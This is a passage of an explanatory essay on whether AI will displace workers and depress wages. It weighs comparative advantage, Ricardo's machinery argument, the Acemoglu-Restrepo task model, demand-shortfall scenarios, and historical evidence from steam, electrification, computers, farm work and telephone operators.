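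Wages can fall until employers find it worth hiring people again. The optimistic version of this argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work at which their disadvantage is smallest. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht (2026) gives an example in which AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at in-person care. The AI can do an hour's worth of human care in six minutes, but in that time it could have done coding that would take a person ten hours. A person who provides the same care gives up only one hour of their own coding. It therefore makes sense for people to do the care work, even though the AI is better at both jobs.

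Comparative advantage guarantees that people can do something useful, but not that they can live on the pay. If an AI can do an hour of a carer's work in six minutes, nobody will pay the carer more for that hour than six minutes of the AI's time costs. If the AI costs $300 an hour because computing power is scarce, the carer can earn up to $30 an hour, but if it costs $3, the limit falls to 30 cents. Comparative advantage therefore protects wages only while AI, or the robot it needs for physical work, stays scarce and expensive.

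New products and technologies create new tasks, such as maintaining wind turbines. These tasks raise employment only if people can do them better or more cheaply than machines.

### Ricardo's change of mind

The English economist David Ricardo at first believed that these mechanisms would protect workers. He considered an invention that quadruples the number of stockings a worker can make, while demand for stockings only doubles. Stocking makers would lose their jobs, but their employer would still have the money that had paid their wages, and would use it to produce something else. Ricardo was sure people would buy it, because he agreed with Adam Smith that the desire for comforts and luxuries "seems to have no limit or certain boundary".

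Ricardo had changed his mind by 1821, when he gave his book *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, then in its third edition, a new chapter called "On Machinery". *The Machinery Question*, an encyclopedia entry, treats this chapter as the start of a debate that continues today. In it, Ricardo imagines a capitalist who owns £7,000 of buildings and tools and spends £13,000 a year on wages. The workers produce £15,000 of food and other necessities. The capitalist consumes £2,000 as profit and uses the remaining £13,000 to pay the workers again. One year, half the workers build a machine instead of producing necessities.

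| | Normal year | Year of building | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | – | £7,500 | – |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At the end of the year spent building the machine, the capitalist has a valuable machine but only £7,500 of necessities. After taking his usual profit, he has £5,500 left for wages, 58 percent less than before. He has lost nothing by building the machine, so he has no reason to care that most of his workers have lost their jobs. Ricardo concluded that workers' fear of machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error".

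The example shows that job losses are possible, not that they are typical. Ricardo himself pointed out that inventions usually arrive gradually, and that capitalists can buy machines with new savings instead of money that now pays wages. He also expected cheaper goods to increase savings each year until employers could afford as many workers as before. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

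In his 1830 reply, *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, Nassau Senior accepts only two cases in which machinery can lower the general level of wages. In the first, as in Ricardo's example, people build machines instead of making goods for workers. In the second, the machine uses up more of the goods workers need than it produces. Ricardo had described a similar case, in which a farmer replaces 50 of his 100 men with horses and feeds the horses what the men used to eat.

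Both cases could arise with AI. Data centres compete with households for electricity, and companies are using a lot of labour and materials to build them. But a modern firm can borrow or import what it needs, so a building boom is much less likely to use up the money for wages than it was on Ricardo's farm.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Modern economists sort these mechanisms by their effect on the wage bill, the total that employers pay workers. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) distinguish three effects. The displacement effect lowers demand for labour because machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect raises demand for labour because lower costs increase output and spending, including on the tasks people still do. The reinstatement effect also raises it, when new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

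In a hypothetical economy with an income of 100, workers receive 60. Machines then take over tasks that earned workers 6. If the owners of the machines receive that 6 percent of income, workers' share drops from 60 to 54 percent. If the machines halve the cost of those tasks, they save 3 percent of all spending, and by Hulten's theorem output rises by about 3 percent. New tasks then bring workers' share back up to 59 percent. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for machines only 5 percent cheaper than the workers they replace.

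| Wage bill | Machines cut cost by 50% | Machines cut cost by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 |
| After displacement | 54 | 54 |
| After the productivity effect | 55.6 | 54.2 |
| After new tasks appear | 60.8 | 59.2 |

Acemoglu and Restrepo call the technology in the right-hand column "so-so" automation. It is just good enough to replace as many people as a much better machine would, but it saves too little money to create much new demand. Self-service checkouts are a common example, because customers do part of the cashier's work and the shop saves only a little. A mediocre AI that firms adopt widely could therefore be worse for workers than an excellent one.

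In both columns, the new tasks contribute far more to the recovery than the productivity effect. The example leaves out later investment. If higher profits lead firms to buy more equipment of every kind, each remaining worker has more to work with, and the wage bill can grow even without new tasks.

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of US employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. But they infer these effects from industry data such as workers' share of income. That share can also fall for other reasons, such as large companies gaining more power over prices, so some of what they count as displacement may not have been caused by machines.

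### Work that did not exist in 1940

Researchers can look for new tasks more directly by tracking new job titles. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of about 30,000 titles and adds one when enough people start to give it as their occupation. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Technician, wind turbine" in 2010. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) uses successive editions of the index to estimate that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked under titles added since 1940. The figure was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers.

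Advocates of the thesis can easily overstate the significance of the 60 percent figure. The census doesn't count how many people hold each title, so the estimate assumes that if half the titles in an occupation are new, half its workers have new jobs. For their 2026 study, the same economists used what individual respondents had written on their forms and found that 18.3 percent of workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. The older method would have given about a third. If that method exaggerates equally over the longer period, the true figure since 1940 is also about a third, not 60 percent.

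A new job title does not always mean an additional job. A "Solar photovoltaic electrician" might otherwise have been an ordinary electrician, and sommeliers existed long before the title was added to the census in 2010. Still, new work has kept appearing. In 1950, 7.2 percent of workers had jobs introduced in the previous two decades, about the same rate per decade as in the recent data.

AI's effect on jobs depends on whether it is the kind of technology that creates new work. To identify which technologies do, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of jobs. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers do, such as a machine that sorts mail, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, such as a better solar cell for solar installers. Occupations with more augmentation patents gained new job titles and employment.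 Automation patents created no new titles and reduced employment. Their negative effect on employment seems to have grown since 1980, while the positive effect of augmentation has not. To check that patents caused these changes, they used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and found the same pattern.

AI can both replace workers and improve services. A system that drafts contracts, for example, takes over a lawyer's task and also makes legal services better. We therefore can't tell from the historical record which effect will be larger. That record also comes from a period when new tasks nearly always needed a person at first, because someone had to learn a task before anyone could build a machine for it. If an AI system can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, employers may never hire people to do it.

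The new jobs also go to different people. Between 1940 and 1980, many were factory and office jobs with middling pay. Since then, they have mostly been well-paid professional jobs or, for workers without a degree, low-paid service jobs. Autor and colleagues find that young, urban and highly educated people are the most likely to have them. They also find that new work pays about 2 percent more than older work among similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county. The premium is larger for the newest job titles, which suggests that it comes from scarce skills and fades as more people acquire them. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* finds that demand for graduates is likewise highest for new technologies and falls as they mature. People without a degree may therefore have a better chance at AI-related jobs as the technology matures, if those jobs still exist.

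### Who buys the output

All of these mechanisms assume that somebody buys what the more productive economy makes. Former US labour secretary Robert Reich doubts this. In *Who’s Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026), he writes that people in the AI industry have no answer when he asks who the customers will be once AI has eliminated millions of jobs.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas shows how automation could shrink an economy, using an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves, and everyone can be better off. But if machines also pick the coconuts, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so output collapses.

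Imas then turns the parable into a model. People spend a fixed amount whatever their income, plus part of each additional dollar they earn, and in the simplest version nobody invests:

output = fixed spending ÷ (1 − share of each additional dollar that people spend)

In a simple example, workers spend 90 cents of each additional dollar and owners spend 20. If workers receive 60 percent of income, average spending is 62 cents of each additional dollar. With fixed spending of 38, output is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100. If AI reduces workers' share of income to 5 percent, the average drops to 23.5 cents. Cheaper goods raise fixed spending, but only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls by nearly half, to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235) = 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

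The result depends heavily on the assumption that people buy little more when goods get cheaper. If fixed spending rose to 57 instead of 40, output would shrink only if workers' share of income fell below a third. If fixed spending rose above 80, output could not shrink even if workers earned nothing. Imas considers a fall in GDP unlikely, partly because people have always found new things to want, though he thinks weak demand could hold growth back.

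The standard reply is that owners will invest what they do not spend. Albrecht points out that every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to someone. If workers lose ten cents of it, owners gain ten cents, and their savings pay for new buildings and machines. The accounting is right, but it doesn't rule out a slump, because output also equals income in a depression, at a lower level. In Imas's example, the two are equal at 52 just as they were at 100. Firms also invest because they expect to sell something. When Imas adds investment to the model, it has to rise from 15 percent of output to more than half to keep output at 100.

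Interest rates should help close the gap. When people save more than firms want to borrow, rates fall, which makes borrowing cheaper and saving less attractive. But central banks cannot push rates far below zero, because people would rather hold cash than pay a bank to keep their money. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that an economy gets stuck at this limit only when investment prospects are very poor, and that powerful AI should make them excellent. That is convincing while companies are still building data centres and robots, but less so once they have enough. The post also predicts that prices will fall if unemployment rises. Falling prices help people who have savings, but they make a mortgage harder to repay for someone whose wages have fallen too.

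Governments can also tax the owners, or acquire shares in companies, and pay the money to everyone else. In Imas's example, payments that restored the workers' 60 percent of income would raise output to 40 ÷ 0.38 = 105. Imas favours a public investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen, like Alaska's, with shares that people cannot sell. He expects voters to demand something like this well before GDP falls. Transfers solve the problem of missing customers, but they do not change step 4, and none of the workers in the example would get their jobs back.

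If the owners of the machines spend their gains on goods that machines make, output can grow without any hiring. Ricardo similarly noted that a landlord who keeps many servants employs far more people than one who spends the same income on fine clothes and furniture.

"Robots Are Us," a paper by Seth Benzell and colleagues that Imas summarizes, reaches a similarly gloomy result from the opposite cause. In its model, young people save for retirement out of their wages, and those savings pay for the economy's equipment. Longer-lasting software makes programmers more valuable at first, but eventually firms have so much old code that they need few new programmers. Wages fall, so the young save less and the next generation has less equipment. In one simulation, national income first rises 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below where it started. With a much higher saving rate, people end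 up permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which would give governments plenty of time to react.

### The slump scenarios of 2026

In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and its co-author Alap Shah published an essay set in 2028. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) recounts the scenario, in which companies replace staff with AI and then find that demand for their products has disappeared. Share prices fall 38 percent, people who have lost their jobs can't repay their loans, and unemployment passes 10 percent. Actual share prices also fell in the week the essay appeared.

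Albrecht's response is typical of how economists reacted. Falling prices would slow the spiral that the essay says has "no natural brake", because cheaper office work leaves its buyers with money to spend elsewhere. The essay also has consumer spending collapse while AI investment booms, without explaining who the investors expect to sell to. And it generalizes from a few software companies to an economy of 160 million workers, many of them in hospitals, construction and government, where employers change their methods slowly.

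These are good objections to Citrini's version of the story, but they don't rule out 10 percent unemployment. The American rate doubled from 5 percent at the end of 2007 to 10 percent less than two years later, as losses from falling house prices spread through the banks. The brakes Albrecht describes existed then too. A large loss of office jobs could set off a similar crisis if it happened quickly and led to enough unpaid mortgages.

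*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a more careful argument for why firms might automate too much. Suppose ten firms sell to the same customers, who include their own workers. One firm saves $20,000 by replacing an employee who costs $50,000 with an AI that costs $30,000. The employee then spends $30,000 less on the ten firms' products, but the firm that automated loses only a tenth of those sales, or $3,000. It gains $17,000, while the ten firms together lose $10,000. Every firm has the same incentive, so all ten automate and end up worse off. The paper's remedy is a tax on automation equal to the sales that other firms lose. A tax on profits would not help, because automating would still be more profitable.

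The trap exists only if the money leaves the sector. In the paper's basic model, owners spend nothing on the sector's products, and only part of the lost wages returns through new jobs or government payments. If owners and the AI company's staff bought as much as the laid-off workers used to, there would be no loss to tax. The paper therefore shows how sensible decisions by each firm could cause a slump, but not how likely a slump is.

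AI could also cause a recession without replacing anybody. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that spending on AI is strong while other parts of the economy are weak, and that households are spending more because AI has raised the value of their shares. He thinks the boost from household spending is larger than the boost from AI spending, and more fragile. If investors lost confidence in AI, both kinds of spending would fall. This seems more likely to cause a slump in the next few years than the scenario in Citrini's essay, because it requires only that AI disappoint.

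### The cost of changing jobs

Even when an economy replaces every lost job, the people who lost them often do badly. The classic study, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, followed Pennsylvania workers who had been with the same employer for at least six years. Those who left firms in trouble still earned about 25 percent less some six years later than they would have otherwise, a loss of $15,000 a year for someone who would have earned $60,000.

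Many such workers find a new job within months, but it pays less. Some of what they knew was useful only to their old employer, and they start again without seniority. They may also have to choose between moving house and taking whatever work is available nearby.

Losses are much larger when many people are looking for work at once. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter studied American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs. Over the following two decades, the men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. Both studies cover periods when many of the layoffs were in manufacturing. Office workers may find it easier to switch industries, but switching would be harder if AI were taking similar jobs in every industry at the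 same time.

Telephone operators are the closest historical parallel to office workers who lose their jobs to a machine. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T introduced mechanical switching in American cities one at a time, and the number of operators in each city fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade, according to figures from James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross that Autor and colleagues cite. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women who entered the labour market afterwards were as likely to have a job as before, because secretarial and restaurant work was growing. Step 4 therefore held for the city as a whole, but it failed for many of the operators who lost their jobs. Ten years later, the operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid work or not working.

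The number of people who face such losses depends on how fast the change comes. If 4 percent of an occupation's workers retire or leave each year, employers can shrink it by a third in ten years without layoffs, by not replacing those who go. If AI makes the same third unnecessary within two years, only about 8 percent of the original workforce will have left by then, and employers will lay off about a quarter. The slower path still hurts the young people who would have taken the jobs that employers leave empty.

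## What steam, electricity and computers did to output, jobs and wages

Huang argues that productivity and employment have risen together for 300 years, and he is right about the long run. But steam power took about 80 years to raise British productivity noticeably, and British wages lagged behind output for part of that time. American workers fared better with electricity and computers, although many whose jobs were automated ended up in worse ones.

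### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In 1830 Britain still got as much power from water as from steam, and steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of the capital stock, according to Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003). Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal for work that had taken older engines 30, but water power remained competitive for many uses. Steam power became much cheaper only when engineers learned to build boilers that could hold high-pressure steam, which cut the coal needed for the same work to 5 pounds. A horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 by 1870.

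Crafts measures what steam added to growth in output per worker with a sum of two parts:

contribution = (engines' share of national income × growth in steam power per worker) + yearly saving from cheaper steam power, as a share of GDP

Between 1850 and 1870, steam power per worker grew 5.2 percent a year. Income from steam engines was about 1.2 percent of national income, so the increase in steam power added about 0.06 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. Cheaper power saved 1.2 percent of GDP over the twenty years, which added another 0.06 points a year. Railways added 0.26 points, for a total of 0.38.

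*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) gives a revised total of 0.41 points a year, steam's peak contribution, reached nearly a century after Watt's patent. Steam had added 0.01 points a year before 1800, 0.02 from 1800 to 1830 and 0.20 from 1830 to 1850. These figures leave out indirect gains, such as those from factories clustering in large towns. Crafts thinks such gains were negligible before 1850 and larger afterwards, so including them would make the delay clearer.

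The famous inventions affected only a small part of the economy. In 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4 percent of British workers. Output per worker grew by a little under 0.4 percent a year in the sixty years after 1770.

Even so, many more people found work. Britain's population grew 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice as fast as it could have grown in earlier times without pushing wages down. Had the old pattern held, the extra people would have lowered real wages by about a quarter. Instead, real wages rose by almost 12 percent.

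### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that English industrialists "grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". The economic historian Robert Allen thinks Engels was largely right about his own time. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) reports that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages 123 percent. By 1900 real wages were 2.5 times their 1780 level and output per worker was 2.8 times, so wages had mostly caught up.

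Allen argues that the new technology made capital scarce. Demand for machines and mills raised the rate of profit from about 10 percent to more than 20. Owners saved much of that profit and built more mills. By the middle of the century, investment had caught up with the technology, and from then on wages rose along with productivity. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846.

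If Allen is right, AI companies could shorten a similar pause in wage growth by investing much faster than Victorian mill owners did. But wages recovered in Britain because each new mill needed workers, and a data centre full of AI agents may not need them.

Historians also disagree about whether there was a pause at all, because they disagree about wages and prices.

| Source of the estimate | Rise from 1780 to 1840 |
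|---|---|
| Real wages: Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages: Feinstein's pay data with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages: Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages: Gregory Clark | 46.5% |
| Output per worker, newest estimate | 38% |

By Clark's figures, wages rose faster than output. Allen finds them unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher wage estimates. But Crafts points out that Allen's own method gives growth in output per worker of 39 percent, not 46, which already narrows the gap between output and wages.

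Crafts keeps Allen's wage data and still finds that workers' share of national income hardly changed. His result depends on which prices he uses to adjust wages for inflation. Dividing wages by the price of what workers bought, such as food, shows how well they lived, but measuring how workers and owners split the income requires the price of everything the economy produced. The two prices moved differently because Britain made a lot of cotton cloth for export, and cloth was quickly getting cheaper. From 1770 to 1840, output per worker rose 43.9 percent, while wages rose 27.1 percent by the first measure and 39.8 percent by the second.

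Crafts calculates the labour share from the second measure:

labour share = share in 1800 × (growth in wages since 1800 ÷ growth in output per worker since 1800)

Crafts estimates that labour's share of national income was 56 percent in 1800 and 59 percent in 1840, while Allen's estimate falls from 56 to 49 percent over the same period. Allen also found a fall when he used the prices of the time, but he didn't have the GDP and price estimates that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015. On Crafts's figures, profits rose from 17 percent of national income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860. Landowners' rents fell from 22 to 8.5 percent, offsetting nearly all of that increase.

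Crafts has the better data on how Britain divided its income, but the price of food mattered more to workers than the price of exported cloth. Adjusted for the cost of living, their pay rose less than 5 percent between 1800 and 1830, while output per worker rose almost 10 percent. Workers got a poor share of this small gain, but machines did not make Britain much richer for decades, so its history is weak evidence that owners take most of the benefit when machines greatly enrich an economy.

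### The handloom weavers

Some workers did far worse than the average. Machines took over spinning first, which made yarn plentiful, but people still wove it by hand. The number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805.

Then the power loom took over weaving as well. By 1830 weavers' pay had fallen back to 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 weavers remained. In 1805, before this decline, an observer could have cited the weavers as proof that machines raise wages. Today's demand for radiologists and senior programmers is consistent with either stage, the earlier rise in weavers' pay or the later decline.

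Threshing machines similarly took away the winter work of many farm labourers, who rioted between 1830 and 1832. Meanwhile, Britain was creating better jobs, and the number of lower-middle-class families grew from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6 to 15.4 percent of all families. But older weavers were unlikely to get the new clerical jobs.

### Electricity

Electric light was available from about 1880. By 1900 only 3 percent of American homes had it, and electric motors drove less than 5 percent of factory machinery, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, which recounts a 1990 article by the Stanford economist Paul David.

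David blamed the delay on the way factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners mostly used their first electric motors to turn the same shafts, with one motor driving a group of machines. This arrangement, called group drive, saved some energy, but the factory worked much as before.

The large gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Without shared drive shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. They could also build one-story factories with lighter walls and change one department without stopping the whole plant. But David and Wright (2003) point out in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that abandoning a factory that still worked was rarely profitable. Most firms waited until electricity became much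 cheaper, after about 1914, and the investment boom of the 1920s gave them a reason to build new plants. Electricity supplied just over half the power in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

Total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. It had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before that. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of industries, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions. These figures include efficiency gains from every source, so electricity's own contribution was smaller. Over the decade, TFP rose 76 percent in manufacturing but 22 percent, or about 2 percent a year, in the private economy as a whole.

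Pay also rose. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, adjusted for inflation, was 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier. Much of the increase came before the productivity surge, so the surge can't have caused that part. More than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States in the decade before 1914. The First World War and then new laws stopped most of this immigration, and labour became scarce. David and Wright think the high wages helped to raise productivity, because employers became choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep their workers.

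Manufacturing employed about 10.7 million Americans in both 1919 and 1929, even though it produced far more in 1929. Nonfarm employers outside manufacturing added roughly 4 million jobs over the same period. Step 3 of the thesis therefore did not hold for manufacturing as a whole during the sector's best decade for productivity, but step 4 did.

### Computers and Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that you could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had been buying computers for more than thirty years by then, yet productivity was growing more slowly than before. Economists call this Solow's paradox.

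The table uses estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that Crafts compares with his own for steam. It divides growth in American output per hour, in percentage points a year, between computing (including software and telecoms equipment) and everything else.

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| More computing equipment per worker | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
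| Greater efficiency in making that equipment | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Computing already accounted for half of productivity growth in the years when Solow saw no sign of it in the productivity statistics. It added 0.68 percentage points a year, more than steam ever had. Perhaps 0.2 points of that difference arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why people expected so much from computers so soon. Computing accounted for the whole increase in productivity growth after 1995.

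Output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year during the surge, from 1995 to 2004, but by only about 1.5 percent a year over the next fifteen years. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks the newer digital inventions are less important than their admirers believe. Another explanation is that official statistics miss the value of free services such as online search, but Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago has calculated that this missing value is too small to account for the slowdown. Huang's fivefold rise in world GDP within a generation would require AI to raise growth by more, or for longer, than computers did.

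The surge of the late 1990s is good evidence that fast productivity growth and hiring can go together. American payrolls grew from about 117 million people in 1995 to 132 million in 2000, unemployment fell to 4 percent, and real wages rose even for low-paid workers. But productivity also grew fast after the 2001 recession, and payrolls in 2004 were no larger than in 2000. The difference was in demand. Spending by customers and investors raised output faster than output per hour in the late 1990s, but not after the recession.

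### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can also look less productive than it is because statisticians do not count much of the work firms do to prepare for it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) gives the example of a company that wants to take orders online. Its staff must write software, change how they work and teach customers to use the new system. This work has lasting value, but most of it never appears in the accounts as output.

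Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units of goods a year. For two years, 10 of them work on the reorganization instead. Then they go back to making goods, and the new methods add 3 units a year.

| | Before | During the two years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 100 | 90 | 103 |
| New software, skills and methods produced | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| TFP as statisticians measure it | 100 | 90 | 103 |
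| TFP if they counted everything | 100 | 100 | 100 |

1. During the reorganization, statisticians see the same number of workers making fewer goods. They conclude that the firm has become less efficient, although it is making something else of equal value.
2. Afterwards they see the same workers making more goods than ever and conclude that the firm has become more efficient. In fact it is earning a return on an asset that it paid for with 20 units of lost output.
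3. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above where it started, roughly in the shape of a J.

The last row stays at 100 only because the example assumes no real gain in efficiency. If the technology makes the firm more efficient, the same dip and overshoot occur around a rising line.

For a whole economy, the size of the error depends on how fast firms are increasing this uncounted investment:

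true TFP growth − measured TFP growth ≈ uncounted investment as a share of output × (growth of that investment − growth of the capital stock)

If uncounted investment is 3 percent of output and grows 20 percent a year while the capital stock grows 10 percent, official figures understate TFP growth by 0.3 percentage points. If uncounted investment then levels off while the capital stock keeps growing at 10 percent, the figures overstate TFP growth by 0.3 percentage points. Once the two growth rates are equal, the error disappears.

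Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimate the uncounted assets from share prices. When investors value a company at much more than its recorded assets, the researchers attribute part of the difference to software, skills and methods that the accounts leave out. In a revised version of the paper, they calculate that true American TFP was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. For AI, they found the effect was still small but growing.

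These estimates explain little of the slowdown after 2004. The increase in the adjustment from 11.3 to 15.9 percent adds about 0.3 points a year to TFP growth over the following thirteen years, while growth in output per hour fell by around 1.5 points. Since the adjustment was already large in 2004, the official figures must have understated earlier growth as well. Share prices also reflect monopoly power and investors' enthusiasm, so some of the supposed assets may not exist.

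The idea behind the J-curve is much better supported than the numbers, because firms often have to reorganize before a machine is useful. AT&T, the American telephone company, took nearly a century to automate the work of the operators who connected calls. Almost everything else in the business depended on how they did that work. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that the company could begin only after it had adapted the machines and its own organization to each other. But anyone can use the J-curve to excuse disappointing figures, because productivity would also dip if firms were spending heavily on a technology that never pays off.

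### Leaving the farm

The largest movement of workers in American history was out of farming. About 13.6 million people worked on farms in 1910, 9.9 million in 1950 and 4.5 million in 1970. Tractors, fertilizer and better seeds let those who stayed feed a growing population, and food prices fell relative to wages.

Advocates of the thesis often cite the decline in farm employment as their best case, and total employment did grow throughout. The shift was easier because farm employment shrank by an average of 1.8 percent a year over the sixty years, so much of the decline could happen as old farmers retired and their children took other jobs. The decline was faster after 1950, at nearly 4 percent a year, but by then factories and offices were hiring heavily. Many families who lost their farms in the 1930s, when there was less hiring, had nowhere better to go.

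### Telephone operators

The switch to dial telephones was much more abrupt, since smaller cities usually converted all their telephones at once. In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares 261 smaller cities that had switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not yet switched.

After dial telephones replaced operators, young women coming of working age found other jobs, often as secretaries or in restaurants. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, so it looks like new work rather than more of the old jobs. Dial telephones had too small an effect on business productivity to explain this growth. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

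This is one of the best studies of step 4, but it is less conclusive than it sounds. The change to dial telephones removed operator jobs for about 0.7 percent of young women in a city. The estimated effect on young women's employment is almost zero, with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way. That margin is large enough that the study can't rule out that none of the lost jobs were replaced, though this is unlikely. Cities that depended on manufacturing or changed to dial during the Depression also seem to have recovered less well.

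Feigenbaum and Gross followed the operators themselves from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website to trace those who had changed their names on marriage. They compared these women with similar women in the same neighbourhoods and with operators in cities that still connected calls by hand. Operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working ten years later if their city had changed to dial. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, the typical pay for their occupation had fallen by about 5 percent for those in cities with dial and risen by 8 percent for those in cities without it.

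A government survey from the time had similar results. Of 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later and 33 had found work in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

### How much history can prove

People in every generation since Ricardo's have worried that machines would leave them without work, but so far no lasting mass unemployment has followed. American unemployment was around 5 percent in ordinary years before the First World War and again for much of the period since the Second, although output per hour had multiplied in between. Over the same time, most women also found paid work. Given this record, people who expect AI to be different need to explain why.

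The details of the record are less reassuring. The fears of the 1930s and the 1960s faded partly because wars brought unemployment down. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 with a job fell from about 94 percent in the 1950s to about 86 percent in 2019, even though unemployment was low that year. Economists disagree about how much of that decline is due to technology.

People also work much less than they used to. American factory workers worked about 60 hours a week in the late nineteenth century and have worked about 40 since the 1940s, so the hours that once made up 100 jobs now make up 150. Keeping the 60-hour week would not necessarily have left a third of today's workers unemployed, because people would also have earned and spent more. But shorter weeks were part of the adjustment to machines, and workers won them partly through unions and laws. If AI saves a lot of labour, total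 hours could fall again without mass unemployment, provided employers spread the remaining work and people can live on the pay.

Few technologies have been as important as steam, electricity and computing, and three cases are too few to establish a general law. Each also arrived alongside other large changes. Britain's population was growing rapidly as steam power spread, and the United States was closing its borders to most immigrants as its factories electrified. Supporters of the thesis can point to thousands of smaller inventions, from threshing machines to dial telephones, after which people found other work. These examples strengthen the evidence, but only for inventions that resemble past ones.

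Leontief's comparison with horses is about an invention that leaves little work for those it replaces. Railways carried goods between towns, but horses still had to pull them to and from the station, so the number of American horses kept growing for decades after the first railways opened. Around 1915 the country had some 26 million horses and mules. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over the remaining tasks, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. Demand for horses had risen for a century, but only while there was still some work they did better than engines.

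Unlike horses, people can own shares and vote for governments that tax the owners of machines, which may protect their incomes but not their jobs. People are also customers, and some will pay extra for a human teacher or waiter. Most importantly, people can learn new jobs. A telephone operator could become a typist, a nurse or a shop assistant, while a horse could only pull, carry and be ridden.

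A telephone operator replaced by dial service could move to other work because the dial telephone only connected calls and could not type letters or keep a diary. An AI system that answers calls can do both, which is why Amodei thinks AI could be harder on office workers than earlier machines were. Restaurant work, where many of the young women went, is still open to people because it requires a body. The historical record is therefore a fairly good guide to AI's effects while there are still large areas of work that people do better or more cheaply. It becomes less useful as those areas shrink, and no earlier technology shrank them across so many kinds of work at once.

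The delays before earlier gains appeared are a better guide to the next few years. They lasted about 80 years for steam, 40 for electricity and, counting from the first microprocessor, roughly 25 for computers. AI could be faster still, since a firm can start using it without putting up a new building. But managers still have to decide who does what, as AT&T's did. A faster change would also leave workers less time to move than American farmers had.

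## Whether AI already shows in US growth figures

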